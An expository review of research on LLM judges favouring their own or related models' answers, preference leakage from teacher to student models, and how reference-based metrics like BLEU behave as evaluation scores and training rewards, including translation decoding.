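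The bias of 0.52 probably overstates the favouritism, because individual votes are noisy and users preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If one vote in twenty went to the worse answer, many of the few votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a judge that always picked the better answer would still show a measured bias of about 0.36.

To test the effect of familiarity, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, to the same degree whether or not they had written it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did. The researchers could not include GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

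### When the judge's own answer is better

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, general-knowledge and programming questions whose answers they could check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Judges that were better at the tasks preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

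That figure is compatible with a strong bias. When Qwen's maths answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. A strong model's bias rarely causes errors because its own answer is usually the right one. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons where only one answer is right, it could choose its own every time without reading either and still be correct 96% of the time.

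Open-ended advice has no answer key, so a judge's high opinion of its own advice could reflect either quality or bias. One way to remove quality from the comparison is to have several judges rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them:

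self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges favoured their own text, by an average of 1.22 places. The preference persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria. In simulated patient consultations, the preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Ranking itself creates part of the gap. If every judge lifts its own answer by d places, it pushes the other seven down by d/7 on average, and the measured gap is 8d/7. A gap of 1.22 therefore corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 places. But one of the seven outside judges always comes from the same family as the answer's author, so any preference for related models' answers would shrink the gap.

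This method controls for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's preferences. A judge that favors caution will write cautious answers and rank all cautious answers highly, including its own. Ansari and colleagues' measure counts that as self-preference, even though authorship plays no part. In an alignment evaluation, this preference is a serious problem in itself, because the judge's values then determine which model scores as best aligned.

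### A control for hard questions

A judge can also appear to favour itself because it is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that figures like Qwen's 86% come from questions the judge got wrong. Judges are often unreliable on such questions, as in the finance experiment. A judge that guesses picks its own wrong answer half the time, but it would pick another model's wrong answer just as often.

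Their control, from January 2026, replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The judge compares each of them with the same winning answer:

excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

The researchers applied this to 16 models, repeating the experiments of four earlier papers. The table gives some of the results.

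| Judge and task | Picks its own losing answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, open-ended requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

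The tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B picks its own losing answer half the time, as it would by guessing, and does the same with other models' losing answers. When GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own bad summary than another model's. This fits poorly with the recognition theory, because the result comes from one of the news datasets on which Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference.

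Roytburg and colleagues conclude that uncertainty explains 89.6% of measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. But the 89.6% is a simple average over experiments, and it includes reductions of more than 100% where the remaining self-preference was negative. Strong judges kept more of their self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B kept 31% to 40% of it on maths, general knowledge and programming, although the maths figure comes from only 20 questions.

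The control may also subtract some real bias. If a judge favours familiar text, and the substitute answer is just as familiar because a related model wrote it, the bias appears on both sides and cancels out. The excess therefore measures how much more the judge favours its own text than similar text. An evaluator concerned about related models needs to know both this excess and how much the judge favours similar text.

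Chen and colleagues had found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before deciding. When the researchers rechecked this proposed remedy with the new control, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a single story, and the models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

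Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten but allowed each judge a different bias also found no significant average self-preference, though the bias varied widely among judges.

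Labels did affect the scores. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and marked each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". The average score was 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, and the actual source of the selection made almost no difference. Judges evidently give higher scores to text they identify as their own, but it is unclear how often they make that identification without a label.

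By contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that labelling the medical answers with the models' names reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. A judge may not identify an answer as its own from the name, and names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them.

### Grading against a list of criteria

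Many newer benchmarks have the judge go through a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, instead of giving an overall verdict, which leaves less room for the judge's own taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether rubrics also remove self-preference, using 12 models as both judges and candidates.

For a judge J and a candidate G, they looked only at criteria that G's answers had failed. The false-pass rate O(J, G) is the share of these that the judge marked as met. Their ratio compares the judge's rate for itself with its average rate for models outside its family:

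ratio(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G

A judge that is lenient towards all models raises both the numerator and the denominator, so a ratio above 1 means that it is especially lenient towards itself. Replacing the numerator with the rate for related models measures whether the judge is especially lenient towards them.

The clearest results come from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Each criterion was whether a program passes a particular test. The researchers could check this by running the program, but the judges had to decide by reading the code.

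| Judge | False passes, own programs | False passes, unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio makes accurate judges look worse than the difference in rates does. Llama 4 Maverick favours itself by 20 percentage points and GPT-oss-120B by 17, but the ratio is 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick and 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B. GPT-5 stands out on both measures.

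GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot because it writes better programs. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 or 15 on the two hardest groups they compared and 7 on the next, falling to zero on the easiest. General difficulty therefore can't fully explain the ratio, but difficulty specific to GPT-5 could. A model that misunderstood a task when writing the program may well misunderstand it again when grading. Such a repeated error would inflate the model's score even without favouritism.

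Relatives gained too. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's programs, higher than the 6.0 for its own.

On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Few answers failed the criteria, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 32 failures.

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that people wrote, many of them subjective. With no independent ground truth, the researchers used the majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, Gemma 3 27B's was 1.10 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so Maverick was stricter with itself. After adjusting for general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than the panel did, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. Gaps of this size could change the order of leading models. However,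 GPT-5 may sometimes have been right where the panel was wrong.

Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals, global health and communication than in those without a theme. The estimate for communication was the largest but very uncertain. Self-preference did not increase for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

Pombal and colleagues also tested length, perplexity and recognition as explanations. The table gives the combined ratio within each group of answers.

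| Answers compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Judge's longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Recognised as the judge's own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Not recognised | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Length matters most for programs, probably because long ones are harder to check. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 among answers with similarly low perplexity. It is close to 1 on IFEval and HealthBench, but not on LiveCodeBench. Pombal and colleagues read this as evidence against the familiarity theory, although only the LiveCodeBench result clearly contradicts it. Few of the judges' own answers had high perplexity, so the other quarters contain too little data to resolve the question.

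Recognition explains the programming results better, since the bias disappeared when a judge didn't recognise its own program. It is still unclear whether recognition causes the bias. A judge may both label a program as its own and pass it because it evaluates the reasoning as correct.

### A shared taste for model-written text

In 2025 Laurito, Davis and colleagues reported that language models prefer text by language models to text by people. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five models describe the same items. These models then chose between a human description and a model's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether each model's preference was strongest for its own descriptions.

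The results form a table for each kind of item, with a row for each model as writer and a column for each model as selector. Each cell gives the share of choices in which the selector j picked writer i's text over the human one. Żatuchin splits it as follows:

share(i, j) = average + writer effect(i) + selector effect(j) + γ [if i = j] + noise

The writer effect measures how appealing a model's text is to all selectors, and the selector effect measures how much a model favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium γ is what remains on the diagonal, where a model judges its own text, after accounting for these effects. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others.

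| Items | Own model choosing | Other models choosing | Premium γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points |

The combined premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested whether this could be due to chance by reassigning the selectors' identities in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large as the observed one in 17 of them, so the study did not detect a preference by models for their own text. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

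The shared preference was far larger. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human-written ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, and people chose them 29%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product is a different task from grading advice. The selectors also never compared two models' texts directly. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer is relevant to the company's business.

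The same test on another published table, by Tan and colleagues, gave a premium of 14.8 points. Models in that experiment answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. A passage by the same model contains the answer that model would give anyway, so the model may prefer it because it agrees with the content. Product descriptions leave little to disagree about, because all the writers work from the same facts. Advice is closer to the passages in Tan's experiment. A judge that would tell a worker to report falsified safety records to a manager will probably agree with answers that give the same advice, and most readily with its own answer.

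### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study controls for. Ansari and colleagues control for the quality of the answer but not for anything else, such as taste or familiarity, and they find a large effect. Roytburg and colleagues also subtract whatever preference the judge would show for a similar wrong answer, and they find little effect on average. Żatuchin's premium excludes any preference that the models share. A judge could therefore favour its own answers in the first test and show no such preference in the other two.

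Self-preference also depends on the material being judged. Chae and colleagues found none on average when there was no prose to judge, while Ansari and colleagues found a lot when models from the same year judged full answers. This suggests that much of the effect depends on how an answer is written and what it says. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half on the open-ended tasks in *Beyond the Surface* (2025). The rest may come from the content, which rewriting leaves in place.

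Averages also hide differences between judges. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Opposing preferences also cancelled out on HealthBench, where the combined self-preference was near zero even though GPT-5's was substantial. An evaluator who plans to use one judge should test that judge instead of relying on an average.

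Some of the studies that found no self-preference were too small to settle the question. Guey and Bougault, also cited by Żatuchin, found none in four model families but could not rule out effects of up to 13 points. That would be a larger boost than any judge in Pombal and colleagues' study gave itself on HealthBench.

The evidence that judges favor related models is more consistent, at least in studies of several model families. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own text, which excludes self-preference in the narrow sense, but Żatuchin reports that models from a judge's own family still gained 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues used doctors' ratings as the standard and found gains of 6.6 and 11.5 points within two families. Żatuchin's own estimate for related models was slightly negative, but it rests on a single pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

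### A judge from a third family

The usual precaution is to pick a judge that is unrelated to any candidate. To see what this removes, we can split the bias of a judge j towards a candidate c in two:

bias(c, j) = m(c) + k(c, j)

Here m is the bonus that model judges give to model-like text, and k is the extra bonus for text by the judge or its relatives. If the judge is unrelated to the candidates, k is close to zero for all of them. If two candidates also write in an equally model-like way, m cancels and the comparison between them is fair.

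A judge's preference for the way models write skews the ranking when one of the answers comes from a person. Suppose an experienced compliance officer answers the question about falsified safety records in three blunt sentences, and two models give longer, neatly organised answers. A judge from a third model family may be fair between the models and still rank the officer last. The same preference would put a model trained to write like the officer at a disadvantage. Adding judges from other families wouldn't help, because they probably share the preference.

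Length may account for part of m. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, mainly because of their length and language. In one experiment, long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

The same bias affects the choice of references. If a model judges model-written references to be better than human-written ones, that is weak evidence that they are better, even if the judge is unrelated to the model that wrote them. Comparing model judges with one another can't reveal a preference they all share. Laurito and colleagues could detect this preference only because they had people make the same choices.

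## Training on a model's text and being scored against it

Most of the candidates so far resembled the reference writer or the judge because they came from the same model family. Training can also make unrelated models resemble each other. Developers often train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. If evaluators score the student against the teacher's text, or use a relative of the teacher as the judge, the score partly measures how well the student learned to imitate the teacher.

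### From a conduct code to a score

*Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to align a model with the values in an ordinary document without paying people to write or rate answers. The IBM team used the company's 46-page conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Software split the guidelines into 78 passages and the Declaration into 38.

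The teacher was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI. For each passage, it wrote varied questions and answered each one from the passage alone. It also wrote separate questions with two answers, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. After filtering, the conduct code yielded 123,000 questions with one answer and 164,000 with two.

The student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same company. In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to give a high probability π(y | x) to the teacher's answer y to each question x:

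loss = −Σ log π(y | x)

The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used the paired answers:

loss = −Σ log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here y₊ is the faithful answer, y₋ is the unfaithful one, π₀ is the student after the first stage, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant (0.1 in this study). The loss falls when the student makes the faithful answer more likely than before and the unfaithful one less likely. In both stages, the student learns to produce text written by Mixtral.

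The researchers split the synthetic data into training, validation and test sets, with 12,000 test samples for the conduct code and 6,000 for the Declaration. They used BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore to compare each model's answers with "gold test references". They don't say who wrote these references, but it was almost certainly Mixtral. The test questions came from the synthetic data, where Mixtral had already answered each question, and the paper describes no other source of answers.

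Padhi and colleagues considered human studies infeasible, so they also had a judge compare pairs of answers for faithfulness and relevance. The judge was the larger version of Prometheus 2, an open model that specialises in grading. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built this version from Mixtral-8x7B and trained it partly on feedback that GPT-4 wrote. So the teacher, the reference writer and the judge are all Mixtral or models built from it, and the candidates are versions of the smaller Mistral-7B.

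The baseline in the table is Mistral-7B after further training on the document's raw text. It also used retrieval, in which software looked up the most relevant passage and added it to the prompt. A version's win rate is the average share of comparisons it won against the other four.

| Version of Mistral-7B | BLEU, conduct code | Win rate, conduct code | BLEU, Declaration | Win rate, Declaration |
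|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with retrieval | 26.1 | 0.524 | 22.9 | 0.497 |
| Fine-tuned on Mixtral's answers, with retrieval | 32.7 | 0.389 | 31.3 | 0.492 |
| Fine-tuned plus DPO, with retrieval | 32.7 | 0.390 | 31.2 | 0.478 |
| Fine-tuned on Mixtral's answers, no retrieval | 36.7 | 0.603 | 35.6 | 0.649 |
| Fine-tuned plus DPO, no retrieval | 38.5 | 0.615 | 35.7 | 0.640 |

### What the BLEU gain measures

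On the conduct code, the fine-tuned model without retrieval scored 10.6 BLEU points above the baseline, which means its answers were closer to Mixtral's held-out answers. Answers like Mixtral's are what it was trained to produce. A model that learned this perfectly would answer exactly as Mixtral does, so if Mixtral had misread a clause of the code, the model would repeat the mistake and get credit for it.

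Some of the gain probably comes from real knowledge of the code. When a prompt described a colleague who reports incomplete hours on a client project, the fine-tuned model recommended notifying the manager and IBM Counsel. A company's code can determine the right answer to a question like this, whereas nothing did in the earlier example of the falsified safety records. When the code does determine the answer, matching the reference is a sign of quality.

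But the student could also have scored higher by learning the length and phrasing of Mixtral's answers, since BLEU penalises every extra or different word. The baseline never saw an answer by Mixtral. The student's training set also probably contained close variants of most test questions, with Mixtral's answers, because the 123,000 question–answer pairs came from only 78 passages, or nearly 1,600 per passage.

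The gain therefore combines better answers with a bias towards Mixtral's text. All five versions started from Mistral-7B, so any advantage from belonging to Mixtral's family cancels out, but only the student was trained on Mixtral's answers, so the advantage from that training remains. In the post-editing experiment, the translation systems scored at least 9 BLEU points higher against corrections of their own drafts. BLEU points aren't strictly comparable across tasks, but resemblance alone can evidently produce a gain of this size.

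The fairest comparison is between the baseline and the fine-tuned model with retrieval, because both had a passage in the prompt. On the conduct code, fine-tuning raised BLEU by 6.7 points, but the win rate fell from 0.524 to 0.389. Padhi and colleagues also report results for each pair of versions, in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the fine-tuned model with retrieval won 40% of its direct comparisons with the baseline on the conduct code. On the Declaration it won 52%, although its BLEU score was 8.4 points higher than the baseline's.

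Without retrieval, the fine-tuned model beat the baseline in 57% of direct comparisons on the conduct code and 63% on the Declaration. Its average win rate on the code was higher, at 60.3%, because its opponents included the two weak versions with retrieval. The direct comparisons with the baseline are the best evidence that the training improved the answers, but a judge built from Mixtral may favor answers that sound like Mixtral's. Such a bias would help every fine-tuned version, so it can't explain why the ones with retrieval did poorly.

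Padhi and colleagues suggest that retrieval hurt because the passage conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The drop persisted even when they supplied the correct passage. Alternatively, the student may have learned to answer from the question alone, which would make a prompt with a passage unfamiliar. There was no baseline without retrieval, so it is unclear how much of the 10.6-point gain comes from leaving the passage out.

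### Preference leakage

The IBM study can't isolate the judge's bias, because it used only one teacher and one judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, used several of each to measure how much a judge favours the students of a related teacher. They distinguish three ways in which the teacher and judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or through training on its output.
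- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were trained on each set of answers. These student models started from the raw versions, before any instruction training, so that they wouldn't already have learned from another teacher. The teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

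Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of teacher i wins when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for two teachers, slightly rearranged, is:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − WR(i, j)) / (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) + (WR(j, j) − WR(j, i)) / (WR(j, j) + WR(j, i)) ]

If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%, and if the judges agree, it is zero. Both judges see the same answers, so a student that gives better answers wins more often under both, and the score stays near zero. The table gives averages over the two benchmarks.

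| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% corresponds to each student winning about 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other, which is enough to reverse most close rankings.

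The score measures disagreement between two judges, and no people rated the answers, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges are fair. Both may be fair, with Gemini alone favouring its own student. But GPT-4o and Llama may instead have similar tastes and favour each other's students as much as their own. In that case, an evaluator who replaced GPT-4o with Llama to get an independent judge might have changed very little.

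Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between the teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Teacher is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

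In the inheritance tests, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers for a new student, and the original model judged. The bias was almost as strong after this extra round of copying. The measured bias was weakest when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These older judges are less capable, and a judge that often guesses would get a low bias score even if it were biased. The drop to 2.8% may therefore exaggerate how quickly the effect fades within a model family.

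How the student learns matters more than these differences within a family. Students that imitated the teacher's text had a leakage score of 23.6%. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers for DPO, and −2.7% when four of its answers appeared in the prompt without any training. So most of the leakage comes from copying text. IBM's student also went through DPO, but Mixtral had written the answers, so the 5.2% figure doesn't apply to it.

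Leakage grew with the teacher's share of the mixed training data, and there was no safe threshold. The smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up what recurs in the training data, such as format.

Judges seemed to favour their students' answers because the text was familiar, rather than because they recognised whose it was. They identified a student's answer with 30% to 53% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to change their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score for the Llama and Gemini pair fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The remaining preference could come from format, wording or content, since the researchers changed one feature at a time.

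Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming. It was also stronger when the judge's stated reasons concerned fairness than when they concerned completeness. Alignment evaluations contain many questions of the kinds that showed stronger leakage.

Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. With only three models, a difference of about one place could easily be due to chance.

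### Separating the reference writer from the judge

The training experiments by Shi and colleagues avoid some of this overlap. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, for about $40. Two students, Llama 3 8B and a version of Qwen2.5 7B, first learned to imitate these references. Each student then wrote five answers to every prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, making 600,000 verdicts. DPO then trained it to prefer its best answer to its worst.

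The researchers compared several ways to pick the best and worst answers. In some, the student judged the answers, with or without seeing DeepSeek's reference. In others, ROUGE, BERTScore or a separate reward model called ArmoRM ranked them. In the final test, GPT-4 supplied the opposing answers, a version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. The table gives the scores.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
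|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating DeepSeek's references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, ranked by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, ranked by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, self-judged without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, self-judged with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, ranked by ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

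This setup avoids two sources of circularity in the IBM study, because the final score doesn't measure similarity to the teacher's text and the final judge isn't built from the teacher. A student can't score well just by reproducing DeepSeek's phrases, unless GPT-4 models also rate those phrases highly. The student's verdicts on its own answers are circular during training, but they don't enter the final score. If self-judging had only reinforced the student's own preferences, an outside judge would have been unlikely to score it highly.

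The opponent and the judge are also both GPT-4 models, which brings back the kinship effect described earlier for AlpacaEval. DeepSeek's text may resemble GPT-4's closely enough for the judge to favour it. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama suggests this can happen between models from different companies. The gain of 2.3 to 5.6 points from showing the student a reference is less exposed to these problems, because both self-judged versions had already learned from DeepSeek.

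Shi and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek's references with ones by GPT-4o-mini to see whether weaker references still help. GPT-4o-mini is closely related to the Arena-Hard judge. Showing its references during self-judging raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points, to 44.4, but raised its Arena-Hard score by 16.6 points, to 58.3. With DeepSeek's references, Llama had reached almost the same Arena-Hard score, 58.7, but its AlpacaEval score had been 29 points higher.

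Preference leakage could produce this pattern, since GPT-4o is more closely related to GPT-4o-mini than AlpacaEval's older judge is. But Arena-Hard also has more coding and mathematics, where references helped most in the main experiment. And the student that judged itself without references scored 12 points lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o-mini as its teacher than with DeepSeek, so having a teacher related to the judge did not guarantee a higher score. Rejudging the same answers with a model from another company would help to show whether preference leakage is the cause.

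### Overlap with a reference as the training goal

If resemblance to a reference were only a matter of style, training a model to increase it should not make its answers better. Chang and colleagues, who found that BLEU against model-written references predicts users' choices fairly well, tested this by using BLEU as the reward in training. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers. Each gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

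advantage(k) = (Rₖ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R, where Rₖ = BLEU(answer k, reference)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, the researchers used the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote about 45% of the references in the full pool, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the results on four benchmarks, with these average scores.

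| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reward from a preference-trained model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Reward from BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

The BLEU reward improved all three models and worked almost as well as a reward model trained on human preferences. A random reward left the larger Qwen model almost unchanged, at 35.3, and lowered the smaller one to 25.8, so the gain came from the references. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, ranking answers by ROUGE also raised every score, though less than self-judging did, so some of IBM's BLEU gain probably reflects better answers.

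GPT-4.1-mini is related to ChatGPT, so leakage might have contributed to these scores. However, when the researchers used fully model-written references with the larger Qwen model, references from Claude did about as well as those from OpenAI's o4-mini, and both matched the reward model. Claude is unrelated to the judge, so the benefit doesn't depend on using references from a related model.

The human evidence is weaker. Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained model and the model trained on the preference-based reward. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. This shows that the two methods were about equally good, but not that either improved on the untrained model. An automatic fact-checking tool rated the BLEU-trained model as more accurate on two of three datasets and about equal on the third.

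Training towards a reference can also strengthen habits that the reference writer doesn't have. The BLEU-trained Qwen models opened 27% and 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", though the word appeared in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think the training amplified a tendency that Qwen already had.

### Choosing translations with a metric

Translation researchers have compared this kind of optimisation with human ratings more thoroughly. Many systems now use minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system generates a set C of n possible translations of a sentence and a metric M compares each with the others, as if they were references. The system outputs the one with the best average:

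output = the y in C that maximises (1/n) Σ M(y, r), summed over every r in C

The output is the most typical translation in the set, as measured by the metric. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) applied this method to 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each row of the table is a way of choosing the translation, and each column is a metric used to score the result. Ordinary decoding picks the most probable next token at each step. MetricX estimates errors, so lower scores are better.

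| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 18.5 |
| COMET | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 23.2 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 27.1 |

On every metric, the translations selected with that metric score highest. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are both neural networks trained on human ratings, and translations selected with either one also score higher on the other than translations from ordinary decoding. A developer who selected translations with MetricX and reported XCOMET-XXL scores as a precaution would still see a 3.2-point improvement.

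Across six language pairs, professional raters generally found translations chosen with a single metric no better than ordinary ones, and in some languages significantly worse. In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave the same translation, in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation 11 error points and the ordinary one 1, yet both metrics scored the mistranslation higher.

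In earlier studies, people did prefer translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the method used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that current models are fluent without it, which leaves only the loss of accuracy. Raters did score translations chosen by their average rank under several metrics higher than those from ordinary decoding, probably because the metrics' mistakes partly cancel out.

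Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference. It is direct when the metric chooses the output and indirect when the metric influences the training. Training on a teacher's answers is closer to the indirect form. To test that form, they used each of three metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. For English–Chinese, the system trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that metric. But the systems trained on selected data also scored higher than one trained on a random sample in 25 of 27 comparisons, including comparisons on BLEU and other metrics not used for selection. The metrics could therefore establish that selecting data helped, but not which selection was best.

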